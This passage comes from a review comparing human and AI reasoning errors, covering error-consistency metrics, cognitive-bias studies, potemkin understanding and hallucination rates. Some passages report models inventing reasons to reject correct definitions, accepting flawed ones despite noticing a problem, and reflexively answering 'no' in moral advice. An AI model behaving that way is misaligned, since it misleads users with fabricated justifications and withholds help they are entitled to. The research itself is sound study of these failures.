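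κ also provides limited information about how an observer reaches its answers. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two sorting programs can follow different steps and always produce the same list, so similar errors don't prove a similar method. Two people who do sums in exactly the same way, but occasionally slip at random, will have a κ near zero, so their claim that zero consistency implies different methods goes too far when errors are mostly noise.

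### When both are wrong, do they give the same answer?

Error consistency records only whether each answer is right. If a person and a model both misidentify a picture of a cat, κ is the same whether both say "dog" or one says "dog" and the other "bicycle". *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) introduced *misclassification agreement* to capture this difference. The paper draws an analogy to exams, where two students who give the same wrong answers reveal more about how they think than two who only miss the same questions.

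Misclassification agreement uses only the items that both observers get wrong. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) defines it with the same kind of correction for chance. Suppose a person and a model are both wrong about 50 pictures and choose the same wrong label for 30 of them, a rate of 0.6. If each spreads its wrong answers evenly over five labels, they would match by chance at a rate of 0.2. Misclassification agreement is then (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

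The two measures can give different results. Xu and colleagues found that people tended to fail on the same pictures when contrast was greatly reduced, but seldom agreed on the wrong label. Other distortions hid the right answer and made one wrong answer tempting. The researchers call this a "false lead" and found that models sometimes follow the same ones as people. When the false lead is in the picture itself, people and models may well have arrived at the error separately, since both could mistake a blurred cat for a dog without having learned the mistake. But many of the models learned from labels or captions that people wrote, so they could still have inherited the error.

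### Why people must also be compared with each other

Suppose κ between a model and a group of people is 0.2. If κ between one person and another is typically 0.25, the model errs in much the same places as a person would. If κ between people is typically 0.8, the model's errors are very different from a person's. Xu and colleagues therefore divide model–human agreement by human–human agreement on the same pictures, which would give 0.8 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. They leave out pictures so severely distorted that people are only guessing, because people's errors then have hardly any pattern to match.

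They treat human–human agreement as an upper limit, but in principle a model can exceed it. Imagine a test in which each person independently has an 80% chance of getting each question right in one half and a 20% chance in the other. Two people then have a κ of 0.36. A model that always gets the easier half right and the harder half wrong has a κ of 0.6 with each person, because it makes the typical human errors without the random variation that makes individuals differ. A model that always gives the most common human answer could show this pattern.

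### Measuring the direction of a bias

Many tests of cognitive bias use questions that have no right answer, so researchers compare the answers to two versions of the same question. A *signed score*, like the ones Itzhak and colleagues used, measures how far and in which direction the answers shift, with the usual human direction counted as positive.

Researchers can score anchoring, for example, by dividing the difference between the average estimates by the difference between the anchors. Suppose people's estimates of a river's length average 1,500 kilometres after they hear the number 500, and 3,750 after they hear 5,000. Their score is 2,250/4,500 = 0.5. The people and models in this example are imaginary.

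| | Estimate after 500 | Estimate after 5,000 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,750 | 0.5 |
| Model A | 2,000 | 2,900 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Model C | 3,000 | 2,100 | −0.2 |

Model A shows the human bias at less than half its strength in people, while Model C moves away from the anchor. If we measured only how much the answers changed, A and C would look equally biased, and we might wrongly conclude that both had picked up the human bias. Averages can also mislead, because a model that scores 0.4 on half of the questions and −0.4 on the rest averages zero even though the anchor moved every answer. A single positive score doesn't prove much either, since Itzhak and colleagues found that chance features of training could reverse a bias in the same model.

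Even where there is a right answer, the direction of a model's errors can help show whether it shares them with people. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a faulty version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping some words. They expected models to accept too many faulty definitions because people online use technical terms loosely, in effect predicting that models would inherit this looseness. The prediction failed for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which tended to reject correct definitions, sometimes inventing reasons to do so. The fifth model, Claude Opus 4.6, was too lenient, often noticing a problem and accepting the definition anyway.

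An overall accuracy figure would have hidden this difference. But the result does not prove that only machines make this error, because being asked whether a definition is correct may lead people to look for faults too. We would need to know how people answer the same question.

### What makes a comparison fair

The classic puzzles of psychology are widely available online, usually with their solutions. A model that has seen a puzzle in training may give the right answer without being able to work it out, or give the famous wrong answer because so many articles quote it. The same problem, known as *contamination*, affects tests of skill. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* says that models that had seen this programming test's problems in training were more likely to solve them. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test for that reason.

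The remedy is to write new items or alter old ones so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. In the medical-test example, where one person in 1,000 is ill, a positive result means about a 2% chance of illness. If half of all people were ill, it would mean about 95%, because 500 ill people and 25 healthy ones in every 1,000 would test positive. Asking both versions separates three ways of answering:

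| How the solver answers | One in 1,000 is ill | Half are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates correctly | 2% | 95% |
| Ignores the base rate | 95% | 95% |
| Repeats the textbook solution | 2% | 2% |

The wording and conditions of a test can also favour people or machines. A network trained to tell 1,000 categories apart might answer "Border collie" where a person would say "dog". In the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, people chose from 16 broad categories, and the researchers grouped the networks' 1,000 categories to match. Researchers should give people and machines the same instructions, examples and answer options, then reword the instructions for both to see whether the difference remains.

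Identical conditions aren't always fair, though. People in those experiments saw each picture for a fifth of a second, which makes sense for studying the first moments of vision. But someone deciding whether a doctor should overrule an AI system needs to know how well the doctor does with the usual time to look.

This is one form of a more general problem, which the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone described in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). *Competence* is what a system knows or can work out, and *performance* is what it does in a particular setting. Someone who knows how to do long multiplication may still fail without paper, and a model may likewise fail only because it had to answer without writing out its steps. Researchers can test whether a limit like this caused the failure by removing it, or by imposing a similar one on the other side of the comparison.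 But they shouldn't adjust for every limit, because one that a system always has in practice affects everyone who relies on it, whatever its competence.

A person and a model can also reach the same correct answer by different rules. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares the rules that people and AI models gave for puzzles in which coloured grids change according to a hidden pattern. Of the rules that worked, about 5% of people's and 19% of the models' differed from the ones the puzzles' designers intended. People were also much more likely than the models to describe the grids in terms of objects. A person and a model that agree on one puzzle may therefore disagree on another where only the intended rule works.

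Even a fair comparison of answers can't show where an error came from. To find out, researchers have to change a possible cause and see whether the error changes too. The most direct experiment is to train the same network with and without the human errors in its data, but this is expensive. The cross-tuning experiment was more limited, swapping only the example answers that models saw after pretraining. A cheaper approach is to add an invented error to the data, as Mayne and colleagues did with the claim that Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic event. This shows that a model can learn an error from text, but not that it learned any particular human bias that way.

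Researchers can also change the activity inside a trained network. Suppose they find a pattern of activity that appears whenever a question contains an anchor. If they suppress it and the network's estimates stop moving towards the anchor, the pattern is probably part of the cause. They would still have to examine the training to learn why the network developed it.

### The Potemkin study

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that a few exam questions can test a person's understanding only because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it incorrectly and make the same mistake when writing one.

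They formalize this by defining an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every possible definition or example as valid or invalid, with *f*\* as the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a minimal set of items such that any interpretation a person might have that agrees with *f*\* on those items also agrees with it on everything else. A well-designed exam consists of such items.

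The guarantee covers only the interpretations people might have. If a model can misunderstand a concept in a way no person would, it can answer every keystone question correctly and still fail elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages supposedly built to impress a visiting empress. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered no.

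To see how common this is, the researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude-3.5 Sonnet, Gemini-2.0 Flash, Llama-3.3, Qwen2-VL, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. They asked the models to define 32 concepts (12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases), and the models did so correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three more tasks. It had to say whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit a text or a game so that it became an example or stopped being one.

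| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify examples | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generate an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The reported rate for classification is double the share of wrong answers. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will be wrong half the time, and the researchers doubled the figure so that guessing would score 1. They did not double the other two rates. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the scaling inflates the numbers, but it mistakenly halves all three. Halving is hard to reconcile with the results for generating game-theory examples, where Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL had a rate of 1.00 because they failed every time.

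The post's main objection is stronger. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this by simulating stricter keystones that also required several correct classifications. Models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. But the study did not give the tasks to people. It relied on selected examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make, which don't show how often people who define a concept correctly then fail to apply it.

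A human baseline matters most for the psychological biases. The researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists judged whether each writer showed a given bias. The majority view counted as correct. The models disagreed with it on 31% to 41% of classifications, but another psychologist would presumably also have disagreed with it sometimes.

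Some of the generation tasks also required more than understanding the concept. A model might have to write a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (ones where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse) and no repeated numbers. Someone who understands Pareto optimality well could still fail at that, particularly without a chance to check their work, so it is hard to say how much of the 40% reflects a lack of competence.

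Mancoridis and colleagues also looked for contradictions within a model. They asked nine models, including OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, to write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query to classify what it had written. The models contradicted themselves 11% of the time on average, from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. This test needs no outside judge, and it shows that at least some of the failures did not come from a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, such as the belief that haikus follow a five-eight-five pattern. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which GPT-4 and other models frequently couldn't answer questions about text that AI had generated.

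In another automated test, models answered a question from a standard benchmark, wrote related questions and then graded their own answers to them. Their grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time, which the researchers call a lower bound on misunderstanding. But in half of the test, the model had to put a subtle error into an answer and then find it. If it failed to add an error and then correctly found none, the test still counted a failure, so the 31% figure may overstate how often models misunderstand the concepts.

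There appears to be no published repeat of the study with newer models. The closest evidence is *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), which compares how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list the acceptable answers themselves. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 93% to 96% of answers correctly on one set of problems. GPT-5.1 scored 26 percentage points lower at listing answers, and Opus 4.8 scored 8 points lower. Both had a large gap on programming problems. But under a different procedure, GPT-5.1's listing score rose from 67% to 98%, which almost closed the gap. GPT-5.1 therefore knew many of the answers it had failed to list.

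## What tests of reasoning show

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) reports tests of 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. The early models mostly answered trick questions in ways no person would. As models grew, they began to make the same mistakes as people, and by 2023 the best ones had largely stopped making them.

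Most of the questions were short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days. How long does it take to fill half the cave? The answer is 59 days, because the colony doubles on the last day, but many people say 30.

| Solver | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
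| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

GPT-3-davinci-003 gave the tempting wrong answer more often than people did. Some smaller models gave it less than 5% of the time, but only because they didn't understand the question. Asked how long a cave would take to become half full, one of them answered about ten days. Models began making the human mistake once they could understand the puzzle and stopped once they could solve it.

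The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their steps, which explains part of the improvement. But ChatGPT-4 still solved 88% of the puzzles when told to give the shortest possible answer, so it didn't need the steps for most of them. It may have learned the trick behind each type of puzzle. Although Hagendorff and colleagues wrote new versions, subtracting one from the total time still solves every puzzle of the bat type. On another type, GPT-3-davinci-003 went from 2% correct to 92% after seeing two solved examples.

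In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) found fewer human-like mistakes among models of the same period. They gave seven models 12 classic tasks, including the selection task, and repeated each task ten times. GPT-4 was wrong 19% of the time but gave the typical human wrong answer only 4% of the time. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 66% and 22%. One response from Google's Bard correctly identified the two cards to turn over in its reasoning, but named only one of them in its answer.

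The choice of tasks may explain the difference between the two studies. The bat puzzle has one obvious trap, whereas a calculation with several steps can go wrong in many ways. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also found that a model would answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly another, which they counted as another kind of irrationality. People in these experiments normally answer each question once, so we don't know how consistent they would have been.

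### Famous puzzles in disguise

In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave the best-known puzzles to leading models available in early 2026 and did not see the old errors. They then wrote harder tests for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, DeepSeek V3.2 and other models, from eight companies in all, and tested each model with and without written-out reasoning.

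On 50 standard probability exercises from a university textbook, the models averaged 96%. On 20 problems designed to mislead intuition, they averaged 59%, although many of these needed only elementary probability. GPT-5.4 with reasoning did best on these, at 84%. Writing out their reasoning made little difference to the models' scores on the standard exercises but helped most of them considerably on the misleading problems.

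Avena and colleagues also tested models on famous puzzles and on disguised versions with the same mathematical structure. Accuracy was more than 20% lower on average on the disguised versions. Some models still recognised the original puzzle, so this drop may understate how much they depended on recognising it.

Recognizing a familiar problem can also lead to errors. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and sheep are behind the others. You pick a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another to reveal a sheep and offers to let you switch. Switching wins the car two times in three. In one altered version, you want a particular "golden" sheep, which the host can't tell from the ordinary one. After you pick a door, the host opens another and reveals the ordinary sheep.

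Keeping your door is now the better choice. You can't have picked the ordinary sheep, since the host has shown it. If you picked the golden sheep, the host had to reveal the ordinary one. If you picked the car, the host chose between the two sheep at random and would have revealed the ordinary one only half the time. The golden sheep is therefore twice as likely to be behind your door as behind the other closed one. Several models gave the famous answer to the original problem, which is to switch.

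Avena and colleagues conclude that models have inherited flawed heuristics from their training data. Accuracy figures can't establish this, because a model can be wrong without making the usual human mistake. The researchers also did not test people on the same problems, which people would probably find hard. A person who remembers only that you should always switch would fail the golden sheep problem too.

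The models were also easy to mislead. When the prompt included a common wrong answer from a user, accuracy fell by 11% relative to its earlier level. It fell by 7% when the researchers added a faulty argument of their own, and by 34% when they used a faulty argument that another model had produced. Writing out their reasoning did not clearly protect the models. If one model's mistakes are so persuasive to others, a second model may be a poor check on the first.

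### Beliefs and preferences

Probability puzzles test beliefs, which can be true or false. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) compared questions about beliefs with questions about preferences, such as Kahneman and Tversky's gambles. It tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were each represented by an older model and two more advanced ones, one small and one large.

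Larger and more advanced models generally gave more rational answers about beliefs but more human-like answers about preferences. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten questions about beliefs correctly, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six questions about preferences, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. Meta's large model was an exception, giving less rational answers about beliefs than the other large models.

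A forecasting task gave a similar result for beliefs. The models received 40 past values of a quantity that tended to return to its average, and had to predict the next ones. Suppose the average is 100 and half of any departure from it carries over to the next period. If the quantity is now 120, the best forecast is 110. Someone who thinks 80% carries over will forecast 116. People tend to overestimate how much carries over, and so did GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Larger versions of these models came closer to the true figure.

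In an investment task, by contrast, the larger models behaved more like people. The visually prominent parts of a stock's price chart had more influence on how much they invested in it.

Bini and colleagues suggest that larger models have the data and computing power to work out statistical facts, while human feedback makes their preferences more like people's. They did not test either explanation. The results for preferences come from only six questions, and Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku differ by one answer.

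Bini and colleagues count an answer as rational if it fits expected utility theory, so the more human-like preferences may not be flaws. The models gave somewhat more rational answers when told to act as rational investors who use expected utility, which suggests that they could partly apply the theory but did not do so by default. An adviser who knows the theory might answer the same way, knowing that most clients hate losses.

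### Judging causes

Tests of causal reasoning provide stronger evidence against the idea that models simply copy human biases. Suppose a car can fail to start for only two reasons, a flat battery or an empty tank. Each has a 10% chance, and neither affects the other. If the car doesn't start and the tank is full, the battery must be flat. If the tank is empty, the chance of a flat battery is only 10%, because the empty tank already explains the failure.

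When an effect has occurred and either of two independent causes could have produced it, learning that one cause was present should make the other seem less likely. Psychologists call this *explaining away*. People usually lower their estimate of the other cause too little. They also tend to think that the presence of one cause makes the other more likely, even when they don't know whether the effect occurred and have been told that the causes are independent.

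In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) put 11 questions with this structure to more than 20 models and compared the answers with those of 48 New York University students from an earlier experiment. They measured explaining away as the drop in the judged chance of one cause when the other was present rather than absent, given that the effect had occurred. In the car example, the drop is from 100% to 10%, or 90 percentage points. People averaged about 10 points, and most models scored well above that. Most models also treated the two causes as independent.

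However, part of the human "bias" may be sensible. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that something else, such as the starter motor, stops the car. Finding a full tank then raises the chance of a flat battery only to about 36%, and the difference shrinks from 90 points to 26. A mechanic who considered only the listed causes would sometimes replace a good battery. Dettki and colleagues fitted a simple causal model to the answers and found that people allowed more for unmentioned causes than most language models did. The instructions didn't say whether there were any.

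Unmentioned causes of the breakdown can't explain why people linked the two independent causes to each other, so most models did reason better than people on that point. Adding irrelevant sentences to the question made more models link the two causes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning often restored the correct pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in nearly the same way whatever the researchers changed, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers varied much more when it had to answer directly.

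### Does longer reasoning remove biases?

Psychologists often attribute human biases to quick, intuitive judgement that slower thinking can correct. If reasoning models work similarly, they should become less biased as they write out more steps. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Obada Kraishan tested this with seven models from four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without reasoning, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3.

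The test used 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision came in a neutral version and one with a manipulation, such as an irrelevant number. The models answered each version ten times on a numbered scale. Kraishan calculated a signed score by dividing the difference between the average answers by the length of the scale. On an 11-point scale, a score of 0.16 means the manipulation moved the answer by about 1.6 points in the direction of the human bias.

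| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.16 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Framing | −0.34 | −0.40 to −0.25 |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | −0.91 to 0.03 |
| Confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.04 |
| Escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing course of action) | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.03 |
| Availability | −0.04 | −0.07 to 0.01 |

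Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the same direction as in people, and it appeared in every model. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment ran in the opposite direction in every model. With just five decisions per bias, however, only the anchoring and framing results passed Kraishan's stricter test of statistical reliability.

These results don't fit a simple trend of models' preferences becoming more human. They also differ from the results in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. For that paper, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) wrote the decisions as part of a much larger set and tested 20 earlier models. Kraishan reports that those models generally showed biases in the same direction as people. The results may differ because newer models have changed, but Kraishan also used far fewer decisions and scored the answers differently.

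Kraishan suggests that heavy training on human preferences has pushed models past neutrality, and that a chooser who cared only about expected value would produce the loss-aversion scores. But such a chooser would answer two equivalent questions the same way and score zero. If Kraishan is right about the expected-value chooser, the two versions of the loss-aversion questions were not equivalent, and the largest "reversed bias" in the table may not be a bias.

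Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. The size of the bias, regardless of direction, was on average 0.03 higher in the reasoning models than in their non-reasoning counterparts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also did not reliably fall as a model used more reasoning tokens.

The experiment covered a fairly narrow range of reasoning lengths, though, so it can't show what much longer reasoning would do. Claude used between zero and about 800 tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 whenever its reasoning was on, whatever limit Kraishan requested, while DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning model often exceeded the lowest limit.

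Asking a model to repeat every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five decisions, but only by about a tenth on average. With so few decisions, the reduction could be chance. The models could reason at length and still be anchored. Written-out steps help when they let a model carry out a calculation or check an assumption. When a judgement has no calculation to check, a model can build its reasoning on the misleading number.

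### Advice to doctors and moral advice

In *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro for ten cognitive biases using medical cases. Each model answered as 500 imaginary clinicians, who differed in speciality, experience and other characteristics. Each clinician saw two versions of a case with the same medical facts.

*Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports that GPT-4 showed nine of the ten biases tested. GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of answers when the case gave survival rates, but in 12% when the case gave the equivalent death rates. That gap was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 among doctors in earlier research. GPT-4 also rated the same treatment as inappropriate in 85% of cases when the patient did badly and in none when the patient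 did well.

The exception was base-rate neglect. GPT-4 calculated the probability of disease correctly 94% of the time when the disease was common and 93% when it was rare, whereas doctors often struggle with such problems. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no framing effect in the surgery case, and some of its other biases were the opposite of those seen in people.

The 500 imaginary clinicians were all the same model, and asking it to play a doctor may have encouraged it to imitate doctors' biases. The human figures also came from other experiments. The result is therefore better evidence that GPT-4 could reproduce a framing effect than that it would have been more biased than a doctor in the same setting. Both models are now several generations old.

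*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the responses of 285 people with those of GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 on 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems of cooperation (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The models had a stronger preference for doing nothing than people did, even when acting would help more people. They were also more altruistic in the problems of cooperation.

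Preferring inaction is not obviously an error, since many people think causing harm is worse than allowing it. The models were also biased towards answering "no", which is harder to defend. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Anyone who answers "no" when asked whether to leave the call to help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping, has given contradictory advice.

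People did not share the bias towards "no". The bias persisted when the researchers rewrote the dilemmas for another 474 people and when they used everyday conflicts from Reddit. The researchers also found strong biases towards inaction and "no" in the version of Llama 3.1 trained as a chatbot, but not in the pretrained version or in one trained on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that, at least in this model, these biases did not come from human text. People may still have caused the bias towards "no" without sharing it, because chatbot training can involve human judgements.

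*OMIT the Action* (2026) criticises the research for using only 13 pairs of dilemmas and a few families of models. The dilemmas also came from earlier research on people, without a reproducible method for choosing cases likely to reveal the bias. These limitations cast doubt on the exact size of the effect, but less on the "no" answers, which also appeared with different material.

### The order and labelling of options

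Changes much smaller than reversing a question can affect models' answers. Oh and Demberg found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as minor as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that some earlier conclusions about models' moral views don't hold, because the experiments had partly measured reactions to the layout of the questions.

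*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, all from 2024. On multiple-choice opinion questions, the models chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% expected by chance. In separate comparisons between two items, GPT-4o-mini's choice depended on the items' order in 30% of cases, Llama's in 56% and Qwen's in 66%.

Warning the models about such biases greatly reduced their preference for the first option, but similar warnings slightly worsened their performance on decisions involving anchoring and other judgement biases. Huang and colleagues also found patterns of activity inside the two open models that occurred alongside biased answers. Suppressing these patterns reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%, so the patterns probably help cause the bias. Suppressing them also made Qwen noticeably worse at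 some other tasks.

People are sensitive to order too, so careful pollsters rotate the options in a survey. Huang and colleagues did not give people the same questions, so their results don't show that models are worse than people. But a user can easily test a model by asking again with the options reversed, whereas a person would remember the first answer and might try to be consistent.

Old information can also disrupt recall of newer updates. This happens in people too, but Song and colleagues describe research in which the effect was much stronger in models. For example, if a conversation gives a meeting time and later changes it twice, a model might answer with one of the earlier times.

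Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that models also favour answers that are common in text. This can make a model look unbiased on a famous puzzle, but it leads to a mistake on the golden sheep problem.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a test called AA-Omniscience to measure how often models guess instead of declining to answer when they lack the correct answer. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

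The rate differs widely between leading models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. All of these models learned from vast amounts of human text, so that training does not make guessing unavoidable.

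A low hallucination rate doesn't necessarily make a model's answers more reliable. Suppose model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 10, while model B answers 40 correctly, gets 6 wrong and declines 54. A's hallucination rate is 50% (10 wrong out of the 20 it didn't answer correctly), and B's is 10% (6 out of 60). But 11% of the answers A gives are wrong (10 out of 90), compared with 13% of B's (6 out of 46). B gives fewer wrong answers overall, mostly because it answers fewer questions.

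People also guess and overstate their confidence. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people answer difficult general-knowledge questions correctly less often than their stated confidence implies. We can't compare people directly with models here, because the hallucination rate doesn't measure confidence and Artificial Analysis's figures don't include people. A student will guess on an exam that gives no marks for "I don't know". Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model the same reason to guess, unless its developers penalise wrong answers more than declining to answer.

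### How much of the error is random?

Most tests of bias average away the variation between one answer and the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured that variation. They asked each model the same question at least 30 times and separated its error into systematic error and variance. Their main measure, which they call *error-incoherence*, is

variance / (systematic error² + variance)

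The share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency, or variance, is 0% if the model makes the same mistake every time and near 100% if almost none of its error is systematic. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong answer, which a model gives with probability *q*. If we score a right answer as 0 and a wrong one as 1, the mean squared error is *q*. The squared systematic error is *q*² and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*), so the share due to variance is 1 − *q*. That share is 0% for a model that is always wrong and 80% for one that is right 80% of the time. A high share can therefore be a good sign, because a majority vote among the second model's answers would usually be right.

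Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes. The tasks included difficult science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The share of error due to variance rose as the models reasoned for longer or, in programming tasks, took more actions. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time.

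Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The group with more reasoning still had a much higher share of variance, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

Longer reasoning didn't necessarily cause the inconsistency. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved, and the share of variance fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. An unusually long answer may instead be a sign that the model had difficulty with the problem.

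Bigger models had lower error overall. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, the share of error due to variance fell on easy questions and stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was uncertain. Some of the rise may reflect progress, because in the example above, a model that goes from always wrong to right half the time sees its variance share go from 0% to 50%.

In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards a target. As the networks got larger, their systematic error fell faster than their variance, which means their knowledge of where to go improved faster than their ability to follow a long path there reliably.

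Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, known as *ensembling*, reduced only the variance in its error, as theory predicts. If a model's error is half systematic and half variance, averaging ten answers cuts the total by 45%, and variance then makes up 9% of what remains. Ensembling won't help once an AI agent has done something that nobody can undo, such as deleting the wrong file, because running the agent again doesn't reverse the action.

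Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems on complex tasks are likely to fail inconsistently, without pursuing any stable goal. They caution that a badly chosen training objective could still make the systems' errors mostly systematic. They did not test people on these tasks, so we can't say whether people's errors would be more consistent. The experiment also can't rule out a persistent bias within otherwise erratic behaviour. Kraishan averaged ten answers to each question, which removes most of the variance, and still found anchoring bias in the models.

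### Which tasks produce which errors

How well models reason seems to depend more on the type of task than on any general tendency to be rational or human-like. They do best when they can calculate an answer and worst when wording or presentation can influence a judgement.

| Task | What models tended to do | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook probability | Make few errors | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and others |
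| Causes with a stated structure | Avoid typical human errors, but often neglect unmentioned causes | Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than 20 others |
| Estimates after an irrelevant number | Follow the number, as people do | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3 |
| Differently framed choices | Shift with people in some cases and against them in others | GPT-4; Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 |
| Moral dilemmas | Exaggerate the human preference for inaction and favour "no" | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 |
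| Altered famous puzzles | Sometimes repeat the famous answer | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and others |
| Choices from a list | Favour the first option | GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3 and Qwen2.5 |
| Facts the model doesn't know | Guess often or rarely, depending on the model, by Artificial Analysis's measure | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon |

A model can do very well on one of these tasks and badly on another, even within the same subject. GPT-4 was better than most doctors at calculating the chance that a patient was ill, but its advice on surgery depended on whether the case was worded in terms of survival or death. A good score on probability questions is therefore weak evidence that a doctor can trust the model's recommendations.

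## What tests of perception show

In most tests of perception, the experimenters know the right answer because they drew or chose the picture, so they can count how often people and machines answer incorrectly and check whether both make mistakes on the same pictures.

### Recognising distorted pictures

People and modern image classifiers make too few mistakes on clear photographs of everyday objects for a useful comparison, so researchers blur the pictures, reduce their contrast or add noise. Xu and colleagues reanalysed a set of tests in which people and machines sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as cats and bicycles.

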